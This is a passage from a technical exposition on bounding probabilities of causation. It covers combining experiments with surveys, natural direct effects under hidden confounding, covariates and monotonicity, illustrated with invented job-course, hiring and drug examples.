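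The subtraction explains the result for men. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 21% of all men (70% of 30%). This equals the share of men who would survive if nobody took the drug, so no man who chooses it would survive without it. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men. This equals the survival rate with the drug in the experiment, so no man who avoids it would survive if he took it. Together, these results leave no uncertainty about the overlap, because no man would survive both with and without the drug.

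Mueller and Pearl chose these figures to give single values. Dawid and Senn keep the experimental rates but change the survey so that these zeros disappear, and the probability of benefit can then lie anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40. They also observe that in the special cases where the interval narrows to a single value, a doctor who knew which option a patient wants could predict with certainty the outcome of at least one of the two treatments. Few real diseases are likely to meet this condition.

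### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The within-group bounds also answer questions about people whose treatment and outcome we know. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that a treated person with the good outcome would not have had it without treatment. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that an untreated person without the good outcome would have had it with treatment:

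PN = P(Y0=0 | T=1, Y=1)

PS = P(Y1=1 | T=0, Y=0)

PN therefore concerns employed attenders, and PS concerns non-attenders without work. These are the only two rows of the survey table that can contain helped people, so

P(Y1=1, Y0=0) = P(T=1, Y=1)·PN + P(T=0, Y=0)·PS.

Dividing each group's bounds on benefit by the size of its row gives the sharp bounds:

max{0, (P(Y=1) − a) / P(T=1, Y=1)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, (1 − a − P(T=0, Y=0)) / P(T=1, Y=1)}

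max{0, (b − P(Y=1)) / P(T=0, Y=0)} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, (b − P(T=1, Y=1)) / P(T=0, Y=0)}

For an employed attender, the probability that the course was necessary lies between 0 and 0.15/0.30, or 50%. For a non-attender without work, the probability that the course would have been sufficient lies between 0 and 0.15/0.35, or about 43%.

Neither source alone gives any information about PN or PS. The survey does not show how attenders would have done without the course, and the experiment does not show who would have chosen it. Together, they can even determine PN exactly. In an example from *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017), Ann chose to take an aspirin and recovered. People who chose not to take one and recovered make up 12% of the observational data, and the recovery rate in the experiment's untreated group is also 12%. This implies that nobody who chooses aspirin would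 recover without it, so the lower bound on PN is 1. The bounds on PN do not involve b, so the experiment needs only its untreated group.

### Chosen and assigned treatment must have the same effect

All of these results depend on the subtraction 0.50 − 0.15, which is valid only when the survey and the experiment describe the same population and each person has the same outcome whether she chooses an option or a researcher assigns it to her. For example, if people whom the researchers turned away from the course became discouraged and stopped looking for work, the experimental 50% would be too low for people who stay away by choice.

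Mueller and Pearl justify the second condition by assuming that a patient's response depends only on biology. They concede in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect how patients respond. Dawid and Senn find the first condition even less plausible. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but the patients in the two parts differed in important ways from the start, and even those who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. An experiment and a survey usually have much less in common than the two parts of TARGET did.

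The no-assumption bounds provide a partial check. The experimental employment rate must lie between 0.30 and 0.80 with the course, and between 0.15 and 0.65 without it. If a rate falls outside these limits by more than chance can explain, one of the conditions fails. The check can miss smaller errors. If the experiment had recruited slightly more motivated people and found 55% employment without the course instead of 50%, the upper bound on benefit would be 0.25 instead of 0.30, but the rate would still be within the limits.

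Deja recommends a randomised preference design, which can remove doubt about whether the experimental and observational data come from the same population. The design randomly splits participants into two groups, assigns treatments at random in one, and lets people in the other choose their own. An online survey experiment on the effects of partisan media used this design with 7,298 people. The design still assumes that being assigned a treatment has the same effect as choosing it.

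### A general test of sharpness

The within-group argument is convenient, but there is a more general method that does not depend on finding such a trick. It lists every kind of person who could exist, here the four response types among attenders and the same four among non-attenders. The eight unknowns are the shares of these kinds in the population. With the subscript 1 for attenders and 0 for non-attenders, the survey requires

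always₁ + helped₁ = 0.30

never₁ + harmed₁ = 0.20

always₀ + harmed₀ = 0.15

never₀ + helped₀ = 0.35

and the experiment requires

always₁ + helped₁ + always₀ + helped₀ = 0.45

always₁ + harmed₁ + always₀ + harmed₀ = 0.50.

No share can be negative. The task is to make helped₁ + helped₀ as large or as small as possible, which is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve exactly. This population attains the maximum of 0.30:

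| | Always | Never | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenders | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Non-attenders | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The bounds are sharp because the solutions are exactly the possible populations. Mixing two solutions gives another solution, so every value between the minimum and the maximum is possible. If we drop the two experimental equations, the maximum rises to 0.65, which confirms that the 0.80 from combining the marginal intervals was too high.

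Tian and Pearl solved the program symbolically, using software by Alexander Balke that lists the corners of an equivalent problem and returns formulas. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) writes the program for treatments and outcomes with any number of values and adds information about covariates as extra equations. An assumption such as monotonicity can be added just as easily by setting the "harmed" unknowns to zero.

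The drawback is that the number of unknowns grows rapidly with the number of values treatment and outcome can take. If each has n values, a response type lists one outcome for every treatment, so there are nⁿ types and nⁿ·n unknowns. That is 8 unknowns when n is 2, 1,024 when n is 4, and 100 billion when n is 10.

### More than two treatments and outcomes

With several treatments, a question may concern more than two potential outcomes at once. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives the example of an elderly cancer patient choosing between surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. She wants to know the probability that surgery would kill her, chemotherapy would change nothing and radiation would cure her. In an invented experiment, 71% of patients die after surgery, 61% see no change after chemotherapy, and 63% are cured after radiation. A reader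 might naturally guess from these percentages that many patients have all three responses.

A survey of 900 patients who chose their own treatment, also invented, shows otherwise. A patient with this pattern would have died if she chose surgery, stayed the same if she chose chemotherapy, or been cured if she chose radiation. Only 7 + 10 + 72 = 89 of the 900 patients fit that description, so the probability of this pattern is at most 9.9%.

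The lower bound comes from the 72 patients whom radiation cured. According to the experiment, 261 out of every 900 patients would survive surgery. In the survey, 258 of these patients chose surgery, which leaves 3 among everyone else. By the same calculation, at most 12 patients who did not choose chemotherapy would have had a result other than "no change" from it. Therefore, at least 72 − 3 − 12 = 57 of the patients cured by radiation would have died after surgery and had no change after chemotherapy. They make up 6.3% of the 900.

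Li and Pearl's own bounds are recursive. They bound a joint probability of k potential outcomes using bounds on k − 1 of them, and so on down to one. The resulting bounds are valid but often looser than necessary. Deja notes that even some of their lower bounds for a single potential outcome are loose, although Li and Pearl had presented them as sharp.

Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, replaced the recursion with explicit formulas. Let k of the n treatments appear in the question, each with its own target outcome. For treatment j, write αⱼ for the experimental probability of the target outcome, βⱼ for the observed share of people who chose j and had that outcome, and cⱼ for the share who chose j. The upper bound on the probability of all k target outcomes is the smallest of these quantities:

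- the sum of the βⱼ, plus the share of people who chose a treatment outside the question;
- each αⱼ;
- for every set of m ≥ 2 treatments in the question, the sum of αⱼ − βⱼ over the set, divided by m − 1.

The last quantity comes from a counting argument. The difference αⱼ − βⱼ is the share of people who would have the target outcome under j but chose another treatment. A person with all k target outcomes chose only one treatment, so she appears in the sum of these differences at least m − 1 times.

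The lower bound is the largest of 0, the Fréchet term α₁ + … + αₖ − (k − 1), and, for each treatment i in the question,

βᵢ + Σ(αⱼ + cⱼ − βⱼ) − (k − 1),

where the sum runs over the other treatments in the question. This last expression is the general form of the calculation with the 72 cured patients. With two treatments and two outcomes, the formulas reduce to the eight Tian–Pearl terms.

In one invented example with three treatments for high blood pressure, the recursive bounds put the share of patients with a particular response pattern between 42.8% and 58.8%, while the explicit formulas put it between 50.9% and 58.8%. Only the narrower interval shows that most patients have the pattern. Gains of this size are unusual. When Shu and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 random data sets for each of several settings, the formulas gave narrower bounds in 7% to 17% of cases, and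 with three values the average width fell only from 0.169 to 0.166. The formulas are also simpler to compute, which matters more when computing bounds for many groups.

They proved the formulas valid for any number of values, but could confirm sharpness only for three and four values, by comparing the formulas with the linear program. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, later proved them sharp in every dimension. The subtraction that works for two treatments is not enough for three, because it gives the success rate of surgery among everyone who did not choose surgery, but not separately among those who chose chemotherapy and those who chose radiation. The proof therefore has to consider every way of dividing these people between the groups.

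Shu and Li first reduce the linear program to 2ᵏ·n unknowns, which are enough because the question depends only on which of the k target outcomes a person would have. For the upper bound, they construct a population that attains it. For the lower bound, they apply the Fréchet inequality within each group of people who chose the same treatment, as in the job-course calculation. They then treat the division between groups as a flow problem, in which each group can take in a limited number of people with a given target outcome before the target outcomes have to overlap. By a classical theorem on flows, the smallest possible overlap equals the largest of 2ᵏ expressions. They show that all but k + 2 of these can never be positive, and the remaining ones are exactly the terms of the lower bound.

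They also prove a single formula that covers questions about people with a known treatment or outcome, including the many-valued versions of PN and PS. The formula corrects one gap in the earlier work: relabelling the outcomes in a known formula does not always give the sharp bound when the observed outcome is also the target under more than one treatment. For discrete treatments and outcomes, researchers can now compute sharp bounds from an experiment and a survey of the same population without solving a linear program.

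## What if the hidden confounder affects an intermediate variable and the outcome?

In the job-course example, motivation influenced who attended. A hidden confounder can instead affect the outcome and a mediator (a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome) without affecting the treatment. This case matters for questions about discrimination, because they usually concern only part of a treatment's effect.

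Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, consider hiring for a physically demanding job. Gender A (1 for men, 0 for women) may affect the decision Y directly, which is discrimination. It may also affect Y through physical strength M, which the job requires. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Women | Men |
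|---|---|---|
| Share who are strong | 30% | 50% |
| Strong applicants who get the job | 70% | 80% |
| Other applicants who get the job | 30% | 40% |
| All applicants who get the job | 42% | 60% |

Men are 18 percentage points more likely to get the job. How much of that gap would remain if gender could not affect hiring through strength?

### An outcome that combines two circumstances

To isolate the direct route, we have to change a person's gender and leave her strength as it was. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, took this criterion from a 1996 American court ruling, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of a different race or sex if "everything else had been the same". Let M(0) be the strength a person would have as a woman, and Y(1, m) the decision she would get as a man with strength m. Putting the first into the second gives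 the nested potential outcome Y(1, M(0)). The gap then splits into two parts:

natural direct effect = P(Y(1, M(0))=1) − P(Y(0)=1)

natural indirect effect = P(Y(1)=1) − P(Y(1, M(0))=1)

For a woman, M(0) is her actual strength, and Y(1, M(0)) is the decision she would have received if the recruiter had thought she was a man. For a man, M(0) is the strength he would have had as a woman, which is harder to make sense of, especially for anyone who agrees with Greenland and Robins that a treatment should be a condition that could have been different.

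M(0) can be observed only when A is 0, and Y(1, m) only when A is 1, so the two are never observed in the same person. Even an experimenter who could set gender and strength at will would learn about M(0) and Y(1, m) separately, never jointly. Pearl illustrates the problem with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. To measure the drug's natural direct effect, a researcher would have to record how much aspirin each patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug with exactly that dose of aspirin. Randomising patients into two groups is not enough, because each patient is then observed either with the drug or without it.

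The same idea extends to several mediators. Chikahara and colleagues add the number of children, D, as a mediator because an employer who rejects women for having children also discriminates. They then compare Y(1, D(1), M(0)) with Y(0). This is a path-specific effect, in which the treatment takes the value 1 along the chosen paths and 0 along all others.

### One Fréchet interval for each value of the mediator

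Everyone has exactly one value of M(0), so we can split the people who would get the job by that value:

P(Y(1, M(0))=1) = Σₘ P(M(0)=m, Y(1, m)=1).

Each term is a joint probability of two events that we can study separately, so we can bound it with the Fréchet inequalities. If we assume for now that no hidden variable affects gender, strength or the decision, we can read all the marginal probabilities from the table: P(M(0)=1) = 0.3, P(Y(1, 1)=1) = 0.8 and P(Y(1, 0)=1) = 0.4.

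| Value of M(0) | Lower bound | Upper bound | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1 | min{0.3, 0.8} = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Not strong | 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1 | min{0.7, 0.4} = 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

Without the independence assumption, the direct effect could be anything from −22 to 28 percentage points. The usual estimate, in the last column, is 0.52 − 0.42 = 10 points. It looks right because men are ahead by 10 points among both strong applicants and the others. But those observed advantages compare men and women of the same strength. The natural direct effect also depends on whether the people who would be strong as women are the ones whom recruiters would favour as men, and no data show that.

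The figure of 0.52 relies on cross-world independence, the assumption that Y(1, m) and M(0) are independent. This assumption holds if each variable in the graph has its own random disturbance and the disturbances are mutually independent. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, stress that no experiment can enforce or test cross-world independence.

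The share of individual decisions that depend directly on gender is the probability that Y(0) and Y(1, M(0)) differ. This share can't be determined from the 0.52 figure either, so bounding it requires the Fréchet inequalities a second time. With marginal probabilities of 0.42 and 0.52, gender could directly change the decision for anywhere from 10% to 94% of applicants.

### Can both terms reach their extremes at once?

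The two terms whose lower bounds we added can both equal those bounds in the same population, because they involve different potential outcomes, Y(1, 1) and Y(1, 0). The following two populations reach the ends of the interval.

| Would get the job as a man | Low end: strong as a woman | Low end: not strong as a woman | High end: strong as a woman | High end: not strong as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
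| Strong or not | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only if strong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only if not strong | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both populations reproduce the three marginal probabilities. To match the rest of the data, we can draw each person's strength as a man and the decisions they would get as a woman independently of everything in the table. The causal graph allows this because it restricts only how variables are related within one circumstance. The interval from 0.2 to 0.7 is therefore sharp.

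The low end is hard to believe because it requires that 20% of people would, as men, get a physically demanding job only if they were *not* strong. If we rule such people out, the 40% who would get the job without strength would also get it with strength, so the lower bound rises to 0.4 and the direct effect is at least −2 points.

Missing arrows in a graph can add constraints. Finkelstein and Shpitser (2020), in *Deriving Bounds and Inequality Constraints Using Logical Relations Among Counterfactuals*, use them to show that an event in one circumstance implies an event in another. In one extreme case, the graph has no arrow from gender to the decision, so Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) are the same. Then Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(0), and its probability is exactly 0.42. Their general method turns such implications into bounds and recovers known sharp results, but they leave open which graphs it gives sharp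 bounds for.

### A measured variable that shares a hidden cause with the outcome

Now suppose that some applicants have done manual work before (R = 1). Manual work builds strength and also impresses recruiters, and men are more likely to have done it. Family contacts in the trade, which nobody recorded, help people get manual work and also help them get this job. Miles and colleagues derived bounds for this graph, and published them in 2017 under a new title, *On Partial Identification of the Natural Indirect Effect*. The graph makes the following assumptions:

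- Gender may affect R, M and Y. R may affect M and Y, and M may affect Y.
- A hidden variable H may affect R and Y, but it affects M only through R.
- No hidden variable links gender to the rest: A is independent of R(a), M(a) and Y(a, m).
- Among people of gender a with the same R, M(a) is independent of Y(a, m).

There is no assumption about how M(0) relates to Y(1, m). The consistency rule must also hold, and the data must include men with every combination of R and M.

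The third assumption gives P(M(0)=m) = P(M=m | A=0). For the other input, we average over the men's values of R:

qₘ = P(Y(1, m)=1) = Σᵣ P(Y=1 | A=1, M=m, R=r) · P(R=r | A=1).

The bounds are then

Σₘ max{0, P(M=m | A=0) + qₘ − 1} ≤ P(Y(1, M(0))=1) ≤ Σₘ min{P(M=m | A=0), qₘ}.

Suppose half of men have done manual work, and men get the job at these rates:

| | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|
| Has done manual work | 90% | 60% |
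| Has not | 70% | 20% |

The averages are again q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.4, so the interval is still 0.2 to 0.7. The raw rates would have been misleading, because part of the difference between them comes from manual work and not from strength. If 80% of the men who have done manual work are strong and only 20% of the others are, then 86% of strong men get the job, compared with 28% of men who are not strong.

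Miles and colleagues credit Robins and Richardson (2010) with the bounds for a two-valued mediator without R, and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri (2014) with adding R. Miles and colleagues extended both results to mediators and outcomes with any number of values. With more than two outcome values, their formula can be loose. For example, suppose 30% of people have M(0)=m, and Y(1, m) is 1 for 40% of people and 2 for another 40%. Under the formula, this value of m can contribute up to 0.3·1 + 0.3·2 = 0.9 to the average, as if the same 30% could have both outcomes. The true maximum is 0.6.

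Even with a yes-or-no outcome, the formula is not always sharp once R is in the data, because it uses R only to compute the averages q₁ and q₀. In the low-end population above, only 20% of people would get the job as men whether or not they were strong. But among men who have done manual work, the rates of 90% and 60% mean that at least half would get it either way, and they make up 25% of everyone. So P(Y(1, M(0))=1) cannot be below 0.25. A linear program that includes R attains 0.25, so the published lower bound of 0.2 is valid but a little too low.

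These bounds can be misapplied in two ways. First, in Y(1, M(0)), R takes the value it would have for a man, so the "direct" effect includes any influence of gender through manual work. Chikahara and colleagues use the bounds with the arrow from A to Y as the only unfair path, which fits the formula only if gender does not affect R. Second, Y(0, M(0)) is the same as Y(0), and its probability can be computed from the data as P(Y=1 | A=0), but Chikahara and colleagues bound it with the same formula. In the first hiring table, that would replace the known 42% with an interval from 0 to 60%.

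### How much of the width comes from the hidden cause?

R is a problem even if H does not exist, because the decision in Y(1, M(0)) depends on R(1) while the strength M(0) depends on R(0), so R has to take two values at once. Chikahara and colleagues call such a variable a witness, after the "recanting witness criterion" of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005). *Efficient and flexible estimation of natural mediation effects under intermediate confounding* (2022) describes variables like R as almost everywhere in applied work.

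If H is absent and the disturbances are independent, only the joint probability of R(1) and R(0) is missing. Suppose 20% of women have done manual work, and that 70% of them are strong, compared with 20% of other women. Let π be the share of people who would have done manual work as either gender. Averaging the men's hiring rates over the women's strength gives

P(Y(1, M(0))=1) = 0.53 − 0.10π.

The Fréchet inequalities put π between 0 and 0.2, so the answer lies between 0.51 and 0.53. If being a man never keeps anyone out of manual work, π is 0.2 and the answer is exactly 0.51. Once family contacts are included, this interval is no longer valid, because H then connects R(0), and through it M(0), to the decision a person would get as a man.

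Miles and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria who started on one of two drug combinations. They asked how much of the difference in treatment failure was due to patients adhering to one regimen better than the other. Toxicity in the first six months can affect both later adherence and failure. Unrecorded biological causes, which correspond to H, probably affect both toxicity and failure.

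The estimated indirect effect changed with the assumptions. Ignoring toxicity and assuming cross-world independence gave a small but statistically significant negative effect. A different assumption, that adherence does not interact with toxicity or early adherence, gave a significant positive effect, although a test suggested that this assumption was false. Without cross-world independence, the intervals were wide and included zero. Of the methods compared, only the one that accounted for toxicity without assuming cross-world independence remains valid when such a hidden cause exists.

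### When the hidden variable affects the mediator itself

The bounds become much weaker if a hidden variable affects both M and Y. Suppose recruiters notice an applicant's general health, which also affects strength but is missing from the data. Strong men may then be hired partly because they are healthy, so the 80% in the first hiring table is no longer the share of all applicants who would be hired if they were strong men.

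The no-assumption bounds still apply to that rate, with strength as the treatment. Of all men, 40% are strong and got the job, and 50% are not strong, so P(Y(1, 1)=1) lies between 0.40 and 0.90. For women, P(Y(0, 1)=1) lies between 0.21 and 0.91.

Subtracting these intervals bounds the controlled direct effect, which compares the two genders with everyone's strength fixed at the same value m. Unlike the natural direct effect, it needs no nested potential outcome, and an experiment that set both variables could measure it. *Improved estimation of controlled direct effects in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2005) computed bounds on it numerically, and Cai, Kuroki and colleagues (2008), in *Bounds on Direct Effects in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables*, found the general formulas. The lower bound is

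P(Y=1, M=m | A=1) + P(Y=0, M=m | A=0) − 1,

and the upper bound is

1 − P(Y=0, M=m | A=1) − P(Y=1, M=m | A=0).

This gives bounds of −0.51 to 0.69 for strong applicants and −0.31 to 0.49 for the others. The width of each interval is the share of men whose strength differs from m plus the same share for women, so the bounds are useful only when nearly everyone has the same mediator value.

The natural direct effect needs one more step. For people who would be equally strong as men and as women, Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(1), which the data on men describe. For everyone else, it is an outcome that nobody has observed. The lower bound on P(Y(1, M(0))=1) is therefore the smallest possible share of people who would have the same strength either way and get the job as men. With a two-valued mediator, this is the largest of 0 and the two values, for m = 0 and m = 1, of

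P(M=m | A=0) + P(M=m, Y=1 | A=1) − 1.

In the example both values are negative, so the lower bound is 0, and the same argument for people who would not get the job leaves the upper bound at 1. P(Y(1, M(0))=1) could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and the direct effect could be anywhere from −42 to 58 points. Other figures could narrow this range. If 90% of women were not strong, and 60% of men were not strong but got the job, P(Y(1, M(0))=1) would be at least 0.5.

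Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander (2021), in *Sharp nonparametric bounds for decomposition effects with two binary mediators*, extended such results to two mediators, the first of which may affect the second. Their linear program has 16,384 unknown probabilities, but each resulting bound on the natural direct effect has only five terms. Four of these come from the overlap calculation above, one for each combination of mediator values. Combining sharp intervals for separate quantities almost always loses sharpness, as with the job course, but they prove that subtracting the direct effect from a known total effect does not. Here the total effect is 18 points, so the interval from −40 to 60 points for the indirect effect is as sharp as the interval for the direct effect.

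Gabriel and colleagues argue that intervals this wide are worth reporting because they show how much a single estimate depends on untestable assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) offers a compromise, in which the analyst limits how strong the hidden variable can be. The method divides the usual 0.52 by a factor of at least 1. This factor grows with the hidden variable's association with the outcome and with its association with the treatment among people who have the same mediator value. The direct effect in the example stays positive as long as the factor is below 0.52/0.42, or about 1.24. The calculation still relies on cross-world independence, but only among people who have the same value of the hidden variable.

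## Which observed variables and assumptions narrow the bounds?

The intervals for the job course are wide partly because they use only two facts about each person, attendance and employment. Most studies also record covariates such as age, schooling and earlier jobs, and researchers usually know something about how the treatment works. Adding covariates is the safest option, because they can narrow the bounds without any new assumption about how people respond.

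### Bounds within groups

Suppose the experiment also recorded age, and the younger and older halves of the population responded differently.

| | Work with the course (b) | Work without it (a) | Helped: lower bound | Helped: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Older half | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two halves | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
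| Whole population, ignoring age | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

The share helped in the population is the average of the shares helped in the two halves, so averaging the bounds for the two halves gives valid bounds. They put the share helped between 0.15 and 0.40, instead of between 0 and 0.45. The share harmed must then lie between 0.20 and 0.45, and the disagreement probability between 0.35 and 0.85. These bounds are also sharp, for the same reason as when we split people by attendance. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging preserves sharpness for any quantity that is itself an average over the groups.

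Averaging can't widen the interval. Let p_g be the share of the population in group g. In every group, min{b_g, 1 − a_g} is at most b_g, so its average is at most b. By the same reasoning its average is at most 1 − a. Therefore

Σ p_g · min{b_g, 1 − a_g} ≤ min{b, 1 − a},

and likewise

Σ p_g · max{0, b_g − a_g} ≥ max{0, b − a}.

This follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average, and the inequality is reversed for a convex function. A minimum of linear terms is concave, and a maximum of linear terms is convex. The Tian–Pearl bounds are also maxima and minima of linear terms, so the same argument applies to them.

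The proof also shows that a covariate leaves the upper bound unchanged if the term that is smallest for the whole population is also smallest, or tied for smallest, in every group. The lower bound is unchanged if the same is true of its largest term. Deja proves this for bounds of this type in general, and shows that each bound moves by the gap between the term that is smallest (or largest) overall and the one that is smallest (or largest) in each group, averaged over the population. In the example, the smallest term for the whole population is b. Among the young, who are half the population, 1 − a is smaller than b by 0.10, so the upper bound falls by 0.05.

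A covariate can predict the outcome without narrowing the bounds. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* gives the Jensen argument for outcomes of any kind, but adds that the bounds with and without the covariate are equal only if the conditional probabilities are the same for every covariate value, which is too strong. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, the employment rate is 0.2 with a course and 0.3 without it; in the second, the rates are 0.3 and 0.4. The share helped by the course is at most 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, or 0.25 on average. Ignoring the groups gives an upper bound of min{0.25, 0.65}, which is also 0.25, and the lower bound is 0 either way.

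Other predictive covariates narrow the bounds a great deal. In the earlier invented split by motivation, the course could help at most 20% of the motivated half and 15% of the other half. Measuring motivation would therefore lower the upper bound on benefit from 0.45 to 0.175, which would rule out the 0.225 we got by assuming independence. The lower bound would stay at 0, because the course lowers employment in both halves.

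Deja cites Manabu Kuroki and Zhihong Cai's analysis of 192 breast-cancer patients. Computing the Tian–Pearl bounds within groups lowered the upper bound on the probability of benefit from 0.237 to 0.168 and left the lower bound at 0.

Observed variables can narrow the bounds much more when a question involves several treatments. In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, Shu, Lei and Li (2027) invent a study of 900 people and a drug against diabetes, and ask what share of people would stay healthy with regular use, become prediabetic with occasional use and become diabetic with none. Each outcome has a probability above 0.55 under its own treatment, and the upper bound on the share of people with all three responses is 0.551. Splitting the sample by family history lowers that bound to 0.033. They built the example so that a different one of the three outcomes is rare in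 each of the three family-history groups, occurring in only one person in thirty.

### What covariates cannot do

Covariates don't narrow the bounds if we have only the attendance survey and a hidden confounder. The survey's bounds on the probability of benefit are 0 and P(T=1, Y=1) + P(T=0, Y=0). Because each bound has only one expression, the same expression applies in every covariate group, and averaging across groups gives the original interval. Covariates don't change the survey's bounds on the average effect either. In a simulated example from Cooper and colleagues, those bounds were −0.16 and 0.84 both before and after adjustment for a covariate.

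A covariate must also come before the treatment. If we grouped people by how many jobs they applied for after the course, the course would influence who was in each group, and randomisation would no longer make the treated and untreated people within a group comparable. Deja cites a related finding by Jonzon and colleagues that averaging over a covariate affected by the assignment can widen the bounds.

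Using many covariates, even good ones, splits the data too finely. Fifteen yes-or-no covariates define 32,768 groups, and most will be too small to estimate anything from. In principle, groups with the same binding terms can be merged without loosening the bounds, so 16 groups (four lower terms times four upper terms) are always enough for the Tian–Pearl bounds on benefit. However, these groups are hard to identify from a sample.

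Sometimes the covariates are in separate tables, such as one for age and another for schooling, with no data on their joint distribution. Xie and Li add each table to the linear program as its own set of equations. In their test on 1,000 random distributions with six covariates, the Tian–Pearl interval for benefit had an average width of 0.397. Using the best single covariate for each bound reduced the width to 0.325, nearly as narrow as the 0.317 obtained by combining all six tables.

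### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, or P(Y1=0, Y0=1) = 0. Since benefit minus harm equals the average effect, benefit is then a single number:

P(Y1=1, Y0=0) = P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) = b − a.

Monotonicity narrows the bounds more, for how little it assumes, than any other common assumption. But the formula also needs b and a, which monotonicity does not supply. In the job-course survey, monotonicity rules out harmed people among attenders without work and non-attenders with work. Neither group could contain helped people anyway, so benefit still lies between 0 and 0.65.

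Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, used data on 219 students in Portugal. For students who studied more than ten hours a week and got a high mark, they estimated the probability that they would have missed that mark if they had studied less. Assuming no hidden confounding, the probability was between 20% and almost 100%, and adding a strong form of monotonicity narrowed it to 57.5%. Without the assumption of no hidden confounding, the range stayed at 0 to 100% under every form of monotonicity they tried.

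The data can contradict a monotonicity assumption. The job course lowers employment on average, so the assumption that it harms nobody is false. The opposite assumption, that the course helps nobody, fits the overall rates and would put the probability of benefit at 0 and the probability of harm at 0.05. But splitting the data by age rules it out, because the course raises employment in the younger half by 30 percentage points.

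A survey of the same population gives another check. If a treatment harms nobody, people who choose freely do at least as well as they would if nobody had the treatment, and no better than if everybody had it. Monotonicity therefore requires

P(Y0=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y1=1).

The men in Mueller and Pearl's drug example fail this check because more of them survive when they choose for themselves than would survive if all of them took the drug, even though the drug raises their average survival. Passing both checks doesn't establish monotonicity, because a drug that helps 30% of people and harms 2% can still pass them.

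It is often more believable that a treatment harms few people than that it harms none. If harm is at most ε, then

b − a ≤ P(Y1=1, Y0=0) ≤ b − a + ε,

and the Fréchet bounds continue to apply. If we were sure that the job course harms at most 10% of people, it could help at most 5%.

Hashimoto and colleagues extend such limits to several treatments and ordered outcomes, and compute the bounds with a linear program. In one application, they use data from Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee in the late 1980s that randomly assigned pupils to a regular class, a regular class with a teacher's aide, or a small class. They group the scores of 5,967 pupils into quarters and ask how many pupils would score in the bottom quarter in either kind of regular class but above it in a small one.

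| Assumption | Range for this share of pupils |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 26.1% |
| An aide never lowers a pupil's quarter | 6.4% to 26.1% |
| A small class never does worse than a class with an aide | 0 to 6.4% |
| Both, each with up to 5% of pupils as exceptions | 1.4% to 11.4% |
| More support never lowers the quarter, and raises it by at most one | 6.4% |

The last assumption is stronger than it needs to be. If an aide never lowers a pupil's quarter, every pupil at the bottom with an aide would also be at the bottom without one. If a small class never does worse than a class with an aide, the share lifted out of the bottom quarter is the difference between two observed percentages, 6.4%. The limit of one quarter doesn't narrow the bounds any further for this question. The range in the fourth row is 6.4% plus or minus 5 points, so the exceptions we allow widen it by their full amount in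 each direction.

Hashimoto and colleagues call these assumptions reasonable, but the one about aides oddly implies that an aide can hardly raise anyone's score, because it rules out an aide lowering anyone's and average scores were practically the same with and without one. They also suggest that a figure as low as 6.4% might discourage a move to small classes, but 6.4% of all pupils is about a quarter of those who would otherwise be at the bottom.

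Assuming an ordering between groups of people, rather than between treatments, can also narrow the bounds. Cooper and colleagues simulate the effect of college on voting, with hidden confounders such as interest in politics. They assume that people from richer families would on average vote at least as often as people from poorer ones, whether both groups went to college or neither did. A lower bound on the poorer group's voting rate then also holds for the richer group, and an upper bound for the richer group also holds for the poorer one. This narrows the range for the average effect from [−0.16, 0.84] to [0.10, 0.84], so the effect must be positive. The share of people who would vote only if they went to college can't be smaller than the average effect, so it must be at least 10%. The true average effect in the simulation is 0.13, whereas the usual adjustment for family background gives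 0.72.

### Limits on the strength of the confounder

The no-assumption bounds allow the hidden confounder to have any strength consistent with the observed data. They include the case where all non-attenders would find work after the course, which is hard to believe because their lack of motivation would have to make no difference. A sensitivity analysis limits the confounder's strength and shows how the bounds change as that limit varies.

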